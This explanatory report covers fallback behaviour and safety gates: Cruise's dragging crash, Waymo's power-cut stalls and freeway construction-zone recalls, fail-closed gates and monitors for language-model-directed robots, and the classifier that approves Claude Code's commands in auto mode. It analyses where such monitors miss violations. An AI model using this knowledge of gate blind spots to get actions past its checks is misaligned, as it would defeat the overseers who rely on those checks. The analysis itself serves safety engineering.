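A car can also brake for a steel plate when every component works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that comes from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse. Uber's software had such a limit in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. Under the standard, engineers look for conditions that could make the system misread a scene, such as plates, bridges and low sun, then improve the system or restrict when it operates, and test it again.

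The standard also requires manufacturers to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. Track tests can't find these because someone has to design each test first, so manufacturers drive long distances and run simulations. They can also replay recorded sensor data through new software instead of driving millions of miles again after every change. Replay can show that the new software would have braked for a shadow, but not whether the driver behind would have stopped in time.

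## Cruise and Waymo robotaxis: when stopping is not the safe choice

After automatic emergency braking stops an ordinary car, the driver decides what to do next. A robotaxi has no driver, so its software has to decide whether to stay where it is, move out of the way or carry on. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. Robotaxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, blocked streets during a power cut in December 2025 while they waited for answers from remote staff, and in 2026 Waymo cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction.

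### Where to stop

A "minimal risk condition" is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, SAE International's standard for the levels of driving automation. The risk is minimal only compared with the alternatives. In April 2026, a Waymo in Mountain View, California, ran over debris near freeway ramps and stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on. The crash report to NHTSA lists a collision involving the debris and a passenger car, and gives the Waymo's speed as zero.

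| Response | What must keep working | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, and steering on a bend | Traffic from behind, or blocking an ambulance |
| Pull over | Brakes, steering, and sensors to find a clear space | Hitting someone on the way |
| Finish the trip in a reduced mode | Nearly everything | A second failure before the trip ends |

The last of these only postpones the stop, so it is not itself a minimal risk condition.

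At city speeds, a robotaxi can stop in its lane with little more than its brakes. A car travelling at 25 mph and braking at 3 m/s² stops in about 21 m. If it can't steer, it drifts off its path on a bend by roughly d²/(2R), where d is the stopping distance and R is the radius of the bend. On a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 m, that is about 0.2 m. At 65 mph, the car needs 141 m to stop and drifts almost 10 m, which is more than two lanes. A freeway robotaxi therefore needs backup steering even if its only fallback is to stop in its lane.

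Waymo's safety report describes a second braking system, steering motors with separate controllers and power supplies, and a second computer that can bring the car to a stop if the main one fails. A backup computer that only has to stop the car can be fairly simple. It could follow a path that the main computer stored before failing, much as the Black-Box Simplex design does. Pulling over also requires the car to look for cyclists and parked cars, and finishing a trip requires most of its normal driving ability.

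How long the backup has to work also matters. If a backup fails on average once in 1,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a ten-second stop is 1 in 360,000. For a 30-second pull-over it is 1 in 120,000, and for a 20-minute drive it is 1 in 3,000. A nearer stopping place therefore shortens the time the car has to be fail-operational, but the nearest place may be unsafe, such as a railway crossing. Waymo says its cars choose a response according to the road, the traffic and how much has failed.

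### Cruise: the car moved after it had stopped

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the crash. The firm's report, published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, describes what happened on the evening of 2 October 2023:

- A Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane.
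- The Cruise car, travelling at 19.1 mph, began to brake but had slowed only to 18.6 mph when it hit her. It ran over her and stopped.
- Its collision detection software classified the crash as a side impact, although the front of the car had hit her.
- After a side impact of this kind, the software was designed to pull the car out of traffic. The car moved forward about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, with the pedestrian trapped underneath.
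- The car stopped again because it detected abnormal wheel movement, which it treated as a fault. It had not detected that someone was under it.

The misclassification happened because the software wrongly estimated the pedestrian's position at the moment of impact. A wide-angle camera on the left side of the car showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had hit the car and would not have driven on without investigating.

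A correct classification would have kept the car still, but the type of impact was a poor basis for the decision. The decision should depend on whether someone could be under the car or in its way, and a person can fall under a car after a side impact too. By Elkan's rule, if dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as needlessly blocking a lane, the car should stay still unless the estimated probability that its path is clear is above 99.9%. Software should not produce an estimate that high when a tracked pedestrian disappears at the moment of a collision.

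A car that has lightly scraped a barrier on a fast road may be safer moving to the shoulder than staying in the path of the traffic behind it. Cruise's remedy therefore still allowed cars to pull over after some collisions. In November 2023 the company recalled 950 vehicles, stating in its filing that the collision detection software could make a car pull over in some circumstances when it should remain stationary. The update kept the car stationary in those circumstances.

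The filing estimated that, without the update, a similar response with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles by then. The chance of at least one such event in that distance was about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate. By the 3/p rule, Cruise would have had to drive 300 million miles without such an event to show that the rate was below 1 in 100 million. Road testing could therefore easily have missed the problem. A simulation in which a pedestrian ends up under the car would have exposed it, but only if somebody had thought to include that case.

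California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. One reason it gave was that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees had tried to show officials the full video, but that connection problems interfered in some meetings and the employees did not point out the dragging themselves. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

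### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes they first send a request to remote staff to confirm this. The staff answer the request, and the car continues to drive itself.

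Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the power cut had caused a spike in confirmation requests. The requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood waiting in already congested streets. Waymo suspended its service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups. It said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

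San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to get its cars off the road. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, said it was looking into the stoppages, and the DMV said it was discussing emergency plans with Waymo and other companies. A state law passed in 2024 addresses part of the problem. Since July 2026, it has let emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to pass that instruction to its fleet.

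Cruise had a smaller version of the same problem in August 2023, when about ten of its cars stopped in the North Beach neighbourhood. Cruise said a music festival had overloaded the mobile network it used to communicate with them.

### How a queue stops a fleet

A short calculation shows how a routine question can become a traffic jam. The figures are invented. Suppose Waymo has 800 cars in a city, each passing 15 traffic signals an hour. On an ordinary day one signal in 1,000 is dark, and cars ask for confirmation at one dark signal in five. Remote staff then get

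800 × 15 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 2.4 requests an hour.

If the staff can answer 600 requests an hour, they have 250 times the capacity they usually need.

Now suppose a power cut darkens a third of the signals. Each moving car makes 15 × ⅓ × 0.2 = 1 request an hour, so the fleet makes 800 an hour at first. Staff can answer only 600 an hour, so a queue forms. Waiting cars cannot make new requests, so the queue stops growing when 600 cars are moving and 200 are waiting. The average wait is then 200/600 of an hour, or 20 minutes. With half as many staff, 500 cars would be stuck for an average of 100 minutes each.

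In general, if there are N cars, each moving car makes r requests an hour and the staff can answer S an hour, the share of the fleet that is stuck settles at about

1 − S/(Nr)

whenever Nr is larger than S. A real queue would probably be worse, because waiting cars block other traffic and staff need longer to understand a crowded junction. But if the cars asked at one dark signal in ten instead of one in five, they would make only 400 requests an hour and the staff could keep up.

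Asking a person for confirmation less often is also less risky in a power cut than on an ordinary day. The danger is that the car mistakes a working signal for a dark one and drives through a red light after stopping. Suppose it makes that mistake at one working signal in 10,000. On an ordinary day, when few signals are dark, about 9% of the signals it classifies as dark are really working, so it is worth asking a person. When a third of the city's signals are out, the figure is 0.02%, and almost every question is unnecessary. The cars therefore sent the most requests during the power cut, when a person's answer was least useful.

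As a remedy, Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. The gate can then use a different threshold for stopping during a known outage, provided the information correctly identifies which streets have lost power.

The threshold should also rise with the number of cars already stopped. Other drivers can go around one car waiting at a junction, but 200 waiting cars can close off a neighbourhood and delay fire engines. The harm from a false intervention, F in Elkan's rule, therefore increases as more cars stop. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as one isolated stop, but each extra stop during a power cut does 50 times as much harm as an isolated one, the threshold rises from about 0.1% to 50/1,050, or almost 5%.

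A failure rate per car does not show whether cars will halt together. Two fleets of 1,000 cars could have the same rate, with each car halting for ten minutes once in every 1,000 hours. If the halts in the first fleet are independent, on average about 0.2 cars are halted at any moment. If the halts in the second have a common cause, all 1,000 cars halt together every six weeks. As with the channels of a reactor trip system, the designer has to look for causes that all the cars share, and robotaxis share their software, mobile network and remote staff.

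### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and the following spring some of its cars failed to stop for freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing for a recall of 3,871 vehicles, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars and staff better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area.

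According to the filing, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a manoeuvre meant to keep the car safe took it into a place where people might be working on foot.

The remedy made the car better at recognizing construction zones, gave the zones higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is a sensible response to partial evidence, because a full stop on an open freeway would be dangerous if the car was wrong about the zone, and a stop inside a zone could put it in the way of trucks and machinery. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help cars that entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*,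 dates the return of freeway rides to late July.

The incursions began again in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's next filing lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. If those three are among the eight, 18 of the 24 incursions in the two filings happened on four days. Cars that run the same software tend to misread the same arrangement of cones, so one closure can catch several of them before anyone intervenes. A remote team may then have to guide seven cars out of a construction zone, which is harder than guiding one.

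On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police cars during a "traffic break", in which police drive slowly from side to side across all the lanes to hold traffic back and keep the road ahead clear. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that no signs or road markings show drivers what to do in a traffic break, but most people work out that they should stay behind the police. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

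The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways starting 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the incursions had recurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrective work after 18 May. The ban covers driverless testing and passenger rides, and lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has given no timetable.

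Waymo replied that the incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with state officials to resume. It also stopped freeway rides in its other freeway markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) to "evaluate our performance" there, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet, over the closed lanes. It had no permanent remedy by the end of the month, so its passenger service was still keeping off freeways at the start of December. Waymo continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Popa reports that the passenger service carries more than half a million trips a week.

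### Cars that stopped and then set off again

Waymo filed another recall of the same 4,488 vehicles that day, because its cars might not stay stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The fault affected software released before 17 September, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the recall notice. Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed.

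It is hard for a car to tell when an officer's instruction to stop has ended. A red light stays visible until it changes, but an officer may lower an arm, turn around or disappear behind a bus. If the car assumes the instruction has ended whenever it can't see the officer, it will drive on when a passing van blocks its view. If it waits indefinitely for a signal to go, it will block the junction after the officer has left. A reasonable design would have the car keep obeying the instruction for some time after losing sight of the officer, then move forward slowly or ask remote staff.

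Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) says that cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights could set off again before the lights went out. It also mentions features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. The filing suggests that the cars had both a rule against blocking the road and a rule to remain stopped, which can easily conflict.

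Waymo's software update for the buses does not seem to have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had failed, in a query covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

In a third kind of case, the car responded too weakly to a danger. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed but did not stop.

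| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | At first, tighter weather limits and new maps |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software, more remote assistance |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered and stayed in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a remedy |
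| November 2026 | 4,488 | Set off again after stopping for police | New software |

The first remedy for the floods and the current one for the closed lanes both restrict where or when the cars drive. NHTSA records that every affected car had the new weather limits by 20 April, before Waymo filed the flood recall. Restricting a fleet is quick and doesn't depend on the cars detecting the danger in time, but it removes service from many places where they would have driven safely.

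### What a safety case asks of the fallback

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and mainly concerned with driverless cars. It requires the developer to write a safety case, which independent assessors check, but it does not set a maximum crash rate or a list of driving tests. The safety case has to address the standard's long lists of hazards and common mistakes, including faults that affect several components at once and mistakes by the people who support the vehicle.

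A developer relying on a fallback therefore has to show not only that the car will stop, but also that it detects when it can't continue, that the parts it needs for the manoeuvre still work, and that the place and manner of stopping are acceptable in the conditions where it operates. Cruise's car was mechanically able to reach a minimal risk condition, and had in effect already reached one, but Cruise had not shown that the car would stay in that state while someone was underneath it.

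UL 4600 also calls for measurements that reveal when a claim has turned out to be false. For the power cut, the claim might be that remote staff answer within ten seconds. A yearly average would support this claim even if it failed during the power cut, because there are few requests on nearly every day. It would be more useful to measure the longest wait during the busiest hour and to run a test in which a third of the fleet requests help at once.

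*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) sets out Waymo's approach. It divides hazards into those from the vehicle's architecture, such as a failed brake, from its driving behaviour, and from running the service. The safety case has to show the "absence of unreasonable risk" in all three before Waymo releases new software, and Waymo must then check its predictions against what happens on the road. The power cut shows why hazards from running the service need their own analysis. The hardware worked and each car waited cautiously, but the service had too few people to respond to the cars.

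Waymo's freeway record is a straightforward test of such a prediction. When Waymo resumed freeway driving in June, it must have believed that the new software had reduced the risk enough. The 11 later incidents show that the software did not solve the problem, though it may still have reduced the risk. Measuring its effect would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered before and after the update, and how many they handled correctly. The filings count only the failures. The published record of Auto GCAS is also incomplete, because it counts only the rescues.

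### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, over the miles they have driven without anyone at the wheel. Potter and Rivers both cite the first figure alongside the freeway incidents. The figure and the incidents are compatible because crash rates include only collisions. They are unaffected when a car blocks a fire engine for 20 minutes or drives past construction workers without hitting anyone.

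The absence of collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents is only mildly reassuring, because the chance of a collision per incident could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

By a rough calculation, such incidents could have cut Waymo's advantage over human drivers in serious crashes from 95% to about 63% for the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The calculation assumes that Waymo drives 3 million miles a week, that human drivers would have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles on the same roads, and that one closed-lane incident in ten leads to a serious crash. Human drivers would then have had about 3.4 serious crashes over the same distance, and Waymo, at 95% fewer, about 0.17. The 11 incidents would have added another 1.1 to Waymo's total.

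On these assumptions, Waymo would still have been much safer than human drivers overall, and its passengers would have had good reason to prefer it. But most of the remaining serious crashes would have happened in closed lanes, where construction crews, the people most at risk, rely on the cones to keep traffic out. The DMV could therefore reasonably ban the cars from freeways without disputing Waymo's average. The ban could also add risk if people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway drive themselves instead. How much risk it adds, if any, depends on how Waymo's crash rate on freeways compares with theirs, which an average over all its roads does not show.

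## Robots directed by language models: gates that refuse by default

A robotaxi only has to drive, but a robot directed by a language model may have tasks as different as delivering medicine and clearing tables. The model turns an instruction in ordinary language into steps, such as driving to a shelf, finding a box and gripping it. A step that is reasonable in general can still be wrong for a particular robot, room or moment, so designers put a gate between the model and the motors. In two designs from 2026, the gate fails closed, meaning that the robot doesn't take a step the gate can't check.

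### From instruction to movement

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), the model can request actions only from a fixed list. Each action has a record of what must be true before it starts, what permission it needs, how risky it is and how to undo it. For example, before the robot grips an object, the object must be visible and the arm must be ready, and the robot undoes the grip by letting go and pulling back.

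Suppose someone tells the robot to fetch an object from a workspace that people also use:

- The model proposes driving there, locating the object, gripping it and carrying it back.
- The gate allows the driving and locating steps as they are.
- It changes the gripping step to use less force and move more slowly.
- During the movement, a monitor called the "watcher" compares the robot's readings with the limits. If a person comes close, it pauses the robot and asks a human supervisor what to do.
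- The robot continues once the area is clear.

The gate can also deny a request or refer it to a person before anything moves. Changing a request is often better than denying it, because the model doesn't have to plan again.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of research on such gates, lists four conditions to check before a robot moves. The robot's information about the world must be reliable enough for the action, the movement must be physically possible, the rules for the task and place must permit it, and someone must be able to reconstruct the decision later. The model's confidence can't replace the first check, because a model can be very confident about a step it worked out from a wrong map.

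The acceptable age of information depends on the action. A map of the shelves may be usable for weeks. But if a robot moving at 1.2 m/s and a person walking at 1.4 m/s approach each other, the gap shrinks by 1.3 m in half a second, so a half-second-old image may be useless for deciding whether to keep going.

Asking a person is most useful when the instruction is unclear. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning-based robots, describes a planner called KnowNo that scores several possible next steps and discards the unlikely ones. The robot takes the remaining step if there is only one and asks a person if there are several. KnowNo's designers use earlier examples to set the cut-off so that the right step is kept in a chosen share of new tasks. That guarantee holds only for tasks like the examples and doesn't cover physical safety.

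A gate of this kind needs separate, named actions to check. Some newer models turn camera images directly into continuous movements, so there is no named action for the gate to look up on a list. Qin and colleagues suggest that the gate would then have to limit the movements themselves, for instance by capping the arm's speed or the space it can reach, which is closer to the Simplex architecture and barrier filters.

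### A test with a simulated robot arm

Qin and colleagues tested their design in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using an industrial arm on a mobile base. In half of the trials, the model requested something forbidden, such as entering a closed area or handling a restricted object. In the other half, the request was acceptable, but while carrying it out the robot committed one of six equally likely violations: using too much force, moving too fast, retrying too often, failing to produce the expected result, entering a forbidden zone or coming close to a person. In another experiment, the researchers introduced failures such as a missed grip or a blocked path and measured how often the robot recovered.

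The researchers compared the full design with five simpler ones. Two of these imitate published systems: AutoRT, which screens proposed tasks against a written "constitution", and RoboGuard, which checks plans against safety rules. They wrote their own versions of both because the original code was not public. The table gives averages over five runs of 200 trials.

| Design | Forbidden requests blocked | Violations detected during the action | Recovered from failures |
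|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules, checked beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Safety checks inside each action | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| Modelled on AutoRT | 96.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
| Modelled on RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Full design | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

Checking requests beforehand worked equally well in three designs. Over all the runs, the full design let through 17 of 507 forbidden requests, typically for an action that was on the list but not permitted in that setting. It refused none of the 493 legitimate requests, so by the 3/p rule its false-intervention rate for such requests is below about 0.6%. However, every request in the simulation was clearly permitted or clearly forbidden. Qin and colleagues expect false refusals in real use, where the boundary is less clear.

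Only the full design and the one with checks inside each action monitored the robot after it started moving. The others were therefore bound to score zero, and the comparison mainly confirms that a gate can't detect a problem that arises after its last check. The full design's lead in recovery came largely from the component that chooses how to respond to a failure. Without it, recovery fell to 31.1%. Even with it, the robot could return to an earlier state in only 53.3% of cases, partly because some actions can't be undone.

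Removing the human approval step also lowered the share of forbidden requests blocked, from 97.2% to 79.3% in a separate set of runs. The approvals were generated at random, so this tests whether the gate waits for an answer but not whether a supervisor would give a good one.

### Why the watcher missed three in four people

The watcher missed 38.7% of violations overall. It detected 75.8% of actions that failed to produce the expected result and 73.5% of cases of excessive speed, but only 24.8% of cases in which a person came close.

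These figures are weak evidence about real sensors, because the simulation decided by chance whether the watcher detected each violation. The researchers set the probability of detection at 30% for a relaxed simulation, 50% for testing, 70% for a real robot working under restrictions and 90% for a space shared with people. All four settings were simulated, including the "real robot" one. They were equally common, so the average probability was 60%, and the watcher's overall detection rate of 61.3% essentially reproduces that average.

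The watcher checked for people only when the probability was above 70%, which was the case only in the shared space. By design, it did not check for them in the other three settings. A quarter of the trials took place in the shared space and the chance of detection was 90%, so the expected rate is 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%, close to the 24.8% observed.

Qin and colleagues call this a calibration problem. It is also a questionable rule for a real robot, because a person who enters an area where nobody is expected may be in more danger than one in a space designed for people and robots to share. When the researchers raised the detection probability to 100% everywhere, the watcher caught 96.4% of all violations. They preferred lower settings to avoid false alarms, but they did not report the watcher's false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many needless pauses the higher setting would cause. By Elkan's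 rule, false alarms would have to be very frequent to justify ignoring people, since a needless pause usually lasts a few seconds and a miss could injure someone.

The paper also reports that its design reduced "unsafe continuation", in which the robot carries on after a violation, from 100% to 22.2%. This is hard to reconcile with a miss rate of 38.7%, but its other results suggest why the figures differ. With the detection probability set to zero, the unsafe continuation rate was only 79.6%. At settings up to 60%, detections and unsafe continuations together made up 79.6% of violations, but at 80% and above, with the check for people on, they made up 96.4%. The difference is about one sixth, which is also the share of violations that involved a person coming close. The count of unsafe continuations therefore probably leaves out people who approached while the check was off, and 38.7% is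 the better estimate of how often the robot carried on.

### What the robot can still do when the gate refuses

*AuthGuard-R*, the other fail-closed design, checks each action against a mission that an operator has digitally signed. The mission specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, any limits on speed or force, and an expiry time. A hospital robot might have permission to take one package of medicine from the pharmacy to nurse station 101 before 14:30. If that station closes, the robot can't deliver to another one until an operator signs a new mission. A second, independent gate checks whether the action is physically safe, and the robot moves only if both gates accept.

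The gate refuses ordinary mission actions if the signature, the state data or the checker fails, because it can't verify that an operator authorised the mission or that the action still fits the robot's surroundings. If it still can, it gives a reason for refusing and may ask for clarification or a new mission.

*AuthGuard-R* does, however, allow emergency actions without a valid mission, under a separate policy. The paper lists four: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. Without this exception, if a robot arm had trapped someone's hand against a table when its mission expired, the gate would refuse to let it open the gripper, because that is a new action, and the hand would stay trapped.

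That policy also sets narrow conditions on the robot's state, because an emergency action can be dangerous in the wrong situation. Opening the gripper can free a trapped hand, but it can also drop a heavy box, and driving to a safe position requires the robot to know where it is. The paper leaves the exact conditions to the designer. The table gives example conditions for a delivery robot with an arm.

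| What has failed | Ordinary mission actions | Emergency actions that could remain available |
|---|---|---|
| The mission's signature or expiry check | Refused | All four |
| The robot's estimate of its position | Refused | Stop, release force, ask for help |
| The sensors in the gripper | Refused | Stop, ask for help |
| The program that runs the gate | Refused | All four, if another program controls them |

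The last row depends on where the emergency policy runs. If the gate's program had to approve emergency actions, the robot would lose them when that program crashed, which is when it would need them. *AuthGuard-R* lists an emergency controller separately from the gate among the parts that have to be trustworthy.

Refusing by default also doesn't help when the mission permits too much. In one test, the robot was supposed to return to its base only if a trusted reading showed that the battery was low. The written mission left out that condition, so the gate allowed the robot to return without the reading. After the researchers added the condition, the gate refused the same action.

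The prototype accepted all seven legitimate actions the researchers tried. Because the sample is so small, the prototype's false-intervention rate could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence.

### One stale map, two wrong decisions

A gate that is independent of the language model can still depend on the same sensors. In an example from Or, a warehouse robot is told to move to a pallet. An old map, or a pallet that blocks the robot's view, makes an aisle appear clearer than it is, so the model proposes a shortcut. The instruction passes its check, and the motor controller may accept the speed because it uses the same map. In Or's figures, the robot needs 0.95 m to stop but can rely on only 0.8 m of clear space. Every component runs normally and none reports a fault, so Or calls this a "silent failure".

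*AuthGuard-R* has the same weakness despite its two gates. If the robot's positioning system reports room 101 while the robot is in room 103, a correct check can approve an action in the wrong room. Adding more gates that rely on the same positioning system would not help. If positioning errors hide the danger of one dangerous action in 100, at least one in 100 gets through however many gates rely on that system, just as a shared fault can defeat every channel of a reactor trip system.

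RoboGuard uses a separate language model, which doesn't receive the user's prompts, to turn general safety rules into specific ones based on a description of the scene. If the description includes a person standing in area 21, the rule against harming people becomes a ban on entering area 21. But if the description leaves out the person, RoboGuard has no basis for that ban.

Designers can give the gate its own sensor, such as a simple distance sensor that the planner doesn't use. They can also make the gate allow for uncertainty. In Or's conservative version, the gate authorises an action only if it would be safe in every situation consistent with the measurements and their possible errors. As the information gets older or less certain, more situations become possible and the gate refuses more often.

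Gao and colleagues describe giving each permission an expiry time. Many robot models plan a short series of movements at once, so the last movement may rely on an image taken well before it begins. When the permission expires, the gate withholds the remaining movements until it has checked them again, and the robot needs a safe way to interrupt what it is doing. Software agents face a related problem when data change between a check and the approved action.

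A timestamp shows that a reading is recent but not that it is correct. A camera knocked out of alignment can keep sending new images that give the wrong positions. Detecting this error requires comparing the camera's readings with a second source that can fail independently. Gao and colleagues point out that the planner and the gate can also share a computer's memory, processor time or power supply, so a single fault may disable both.

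### Stopping safely and starting again

Even a correct refusal leaves open how the robot should stop. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and cutting the power to an arm may make it drop its load. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
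- Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Emergency stops must normally be category 0 or 1, but the standard allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents another hazard. Gao and colleagues recommend an ordered list of fallbacks, and the robot uses one that doesn't depend on the failed part. It might slow down under normal control if its motors and sensors work, and use separate brakes if they don't.

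A robot that has stopped safely may still be unable to continue its task. Gao and colleagues distinguish between removing the immediate danger, restoring the conditions needed for the task, and resuming the task. In one of their examples, a robot carrying a mug is about to enter an area that has become off limits. It can put the mug down if a suitable surface is within reach. Before proposing another movement, it has to check that the area is clear, the mug is stable and the goal still makes sense. Someone may have taken the mug in the meantime, which would make the old plan pointless. If the checks fail, the robot should ask for help or end the task.

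A person who takes over also needs time to understand the situation. The robot has to stay safe until then, so a design that relies on human takeover needs a limit on how long the handover can last.

### How much comes from real robots

Almost none of the numerical evidence for these two designs comes from physical movement. Qin and colleagues used one simulated arm and no real sensors. The tests of *AuthGuard-R* used descriptions of actions, some written by hand and some by language models, and did not run the actions on a robot or in a simulator.

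Simulation can show whether a rule blocks a forbidden request and roughly how long the computing takes. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, 99% of the checks before each action took less than a millionth of a second. They estimate that passing messages between programs on a real robot would add 100 to 500 millionths of a second, still short compared with the 1 to 10 thousandths of a second between commands to an arm. But the simulation can't show how often a real watcher would miss a person behind a shelf or mistake a coat for a person.

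RoboGuard has run on real robots, according to Gao and colleagues, and researchers have tested a monitor called Sentinel in simulation and on real mobile robots with arms. Sentinel combines a quick check for erratic movements with a slower check for lack of progress, which uses a model that interprets images. Together, the two checks identified 18% more failures than either did alone.

A trial also has to record whether the gate acts in time, which Or proposes measuring separately from how many unsafe actions the gate catches. A gate that detects 90% of dangerous movements but responds too late to a third of those prevents only 60%. A small physical trial would be a useful start for testing how well a gate detects people. If a robot stopped in time all 50 times someone stepped into its path, its miss rate in such situations would be below about 6%, at 95% confidence.

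## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier that approves an agent's commands

Gates for robots directed by language models have mostly run in simulation, but programmers already use similar gates for coding agents every day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. It used to ask the user before most of these actions. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead, using a second language model to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. Published estimates of the share of dangerous actions the classifier misses range from 6% to 81%, mostly because the testers used very different kinds of dangerous action.

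### A person as the gate

When Claude Code asks for permission, the user is the safety gate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without properly reading them. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

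The ways users avoid the requests provide better evidence. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow every command that starts with "python", which in practice allows anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data like any other program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, which removes the gate's protection altogether. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI, which makes a rival coding agent called Codex, found similar "python" rules in its internal use.

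### One command through the gate

Suppose a user tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program's code, and some may be on the user's computer while others are on a server shared with colleagues. Auto mode treats the agent's actions in one of three ways:

- The agent can read and search files without review, because this changes nothing. The user's own rules for allowing or blocking commands also apply at this point, but auto mode suspends very broad ones such as the "python" rule.
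- It can edit most files inside the project without review, because the user can check those edits later in the project's version history.
- Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier examines each proposed command in up to two stages. In stage 1, it answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If stage 1 flags a command, the classifier receives the same input in stage 2 with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer decides. For example, if the agent proposes a command that deletes branches from the shared server, the classifier should block it in stage 2, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

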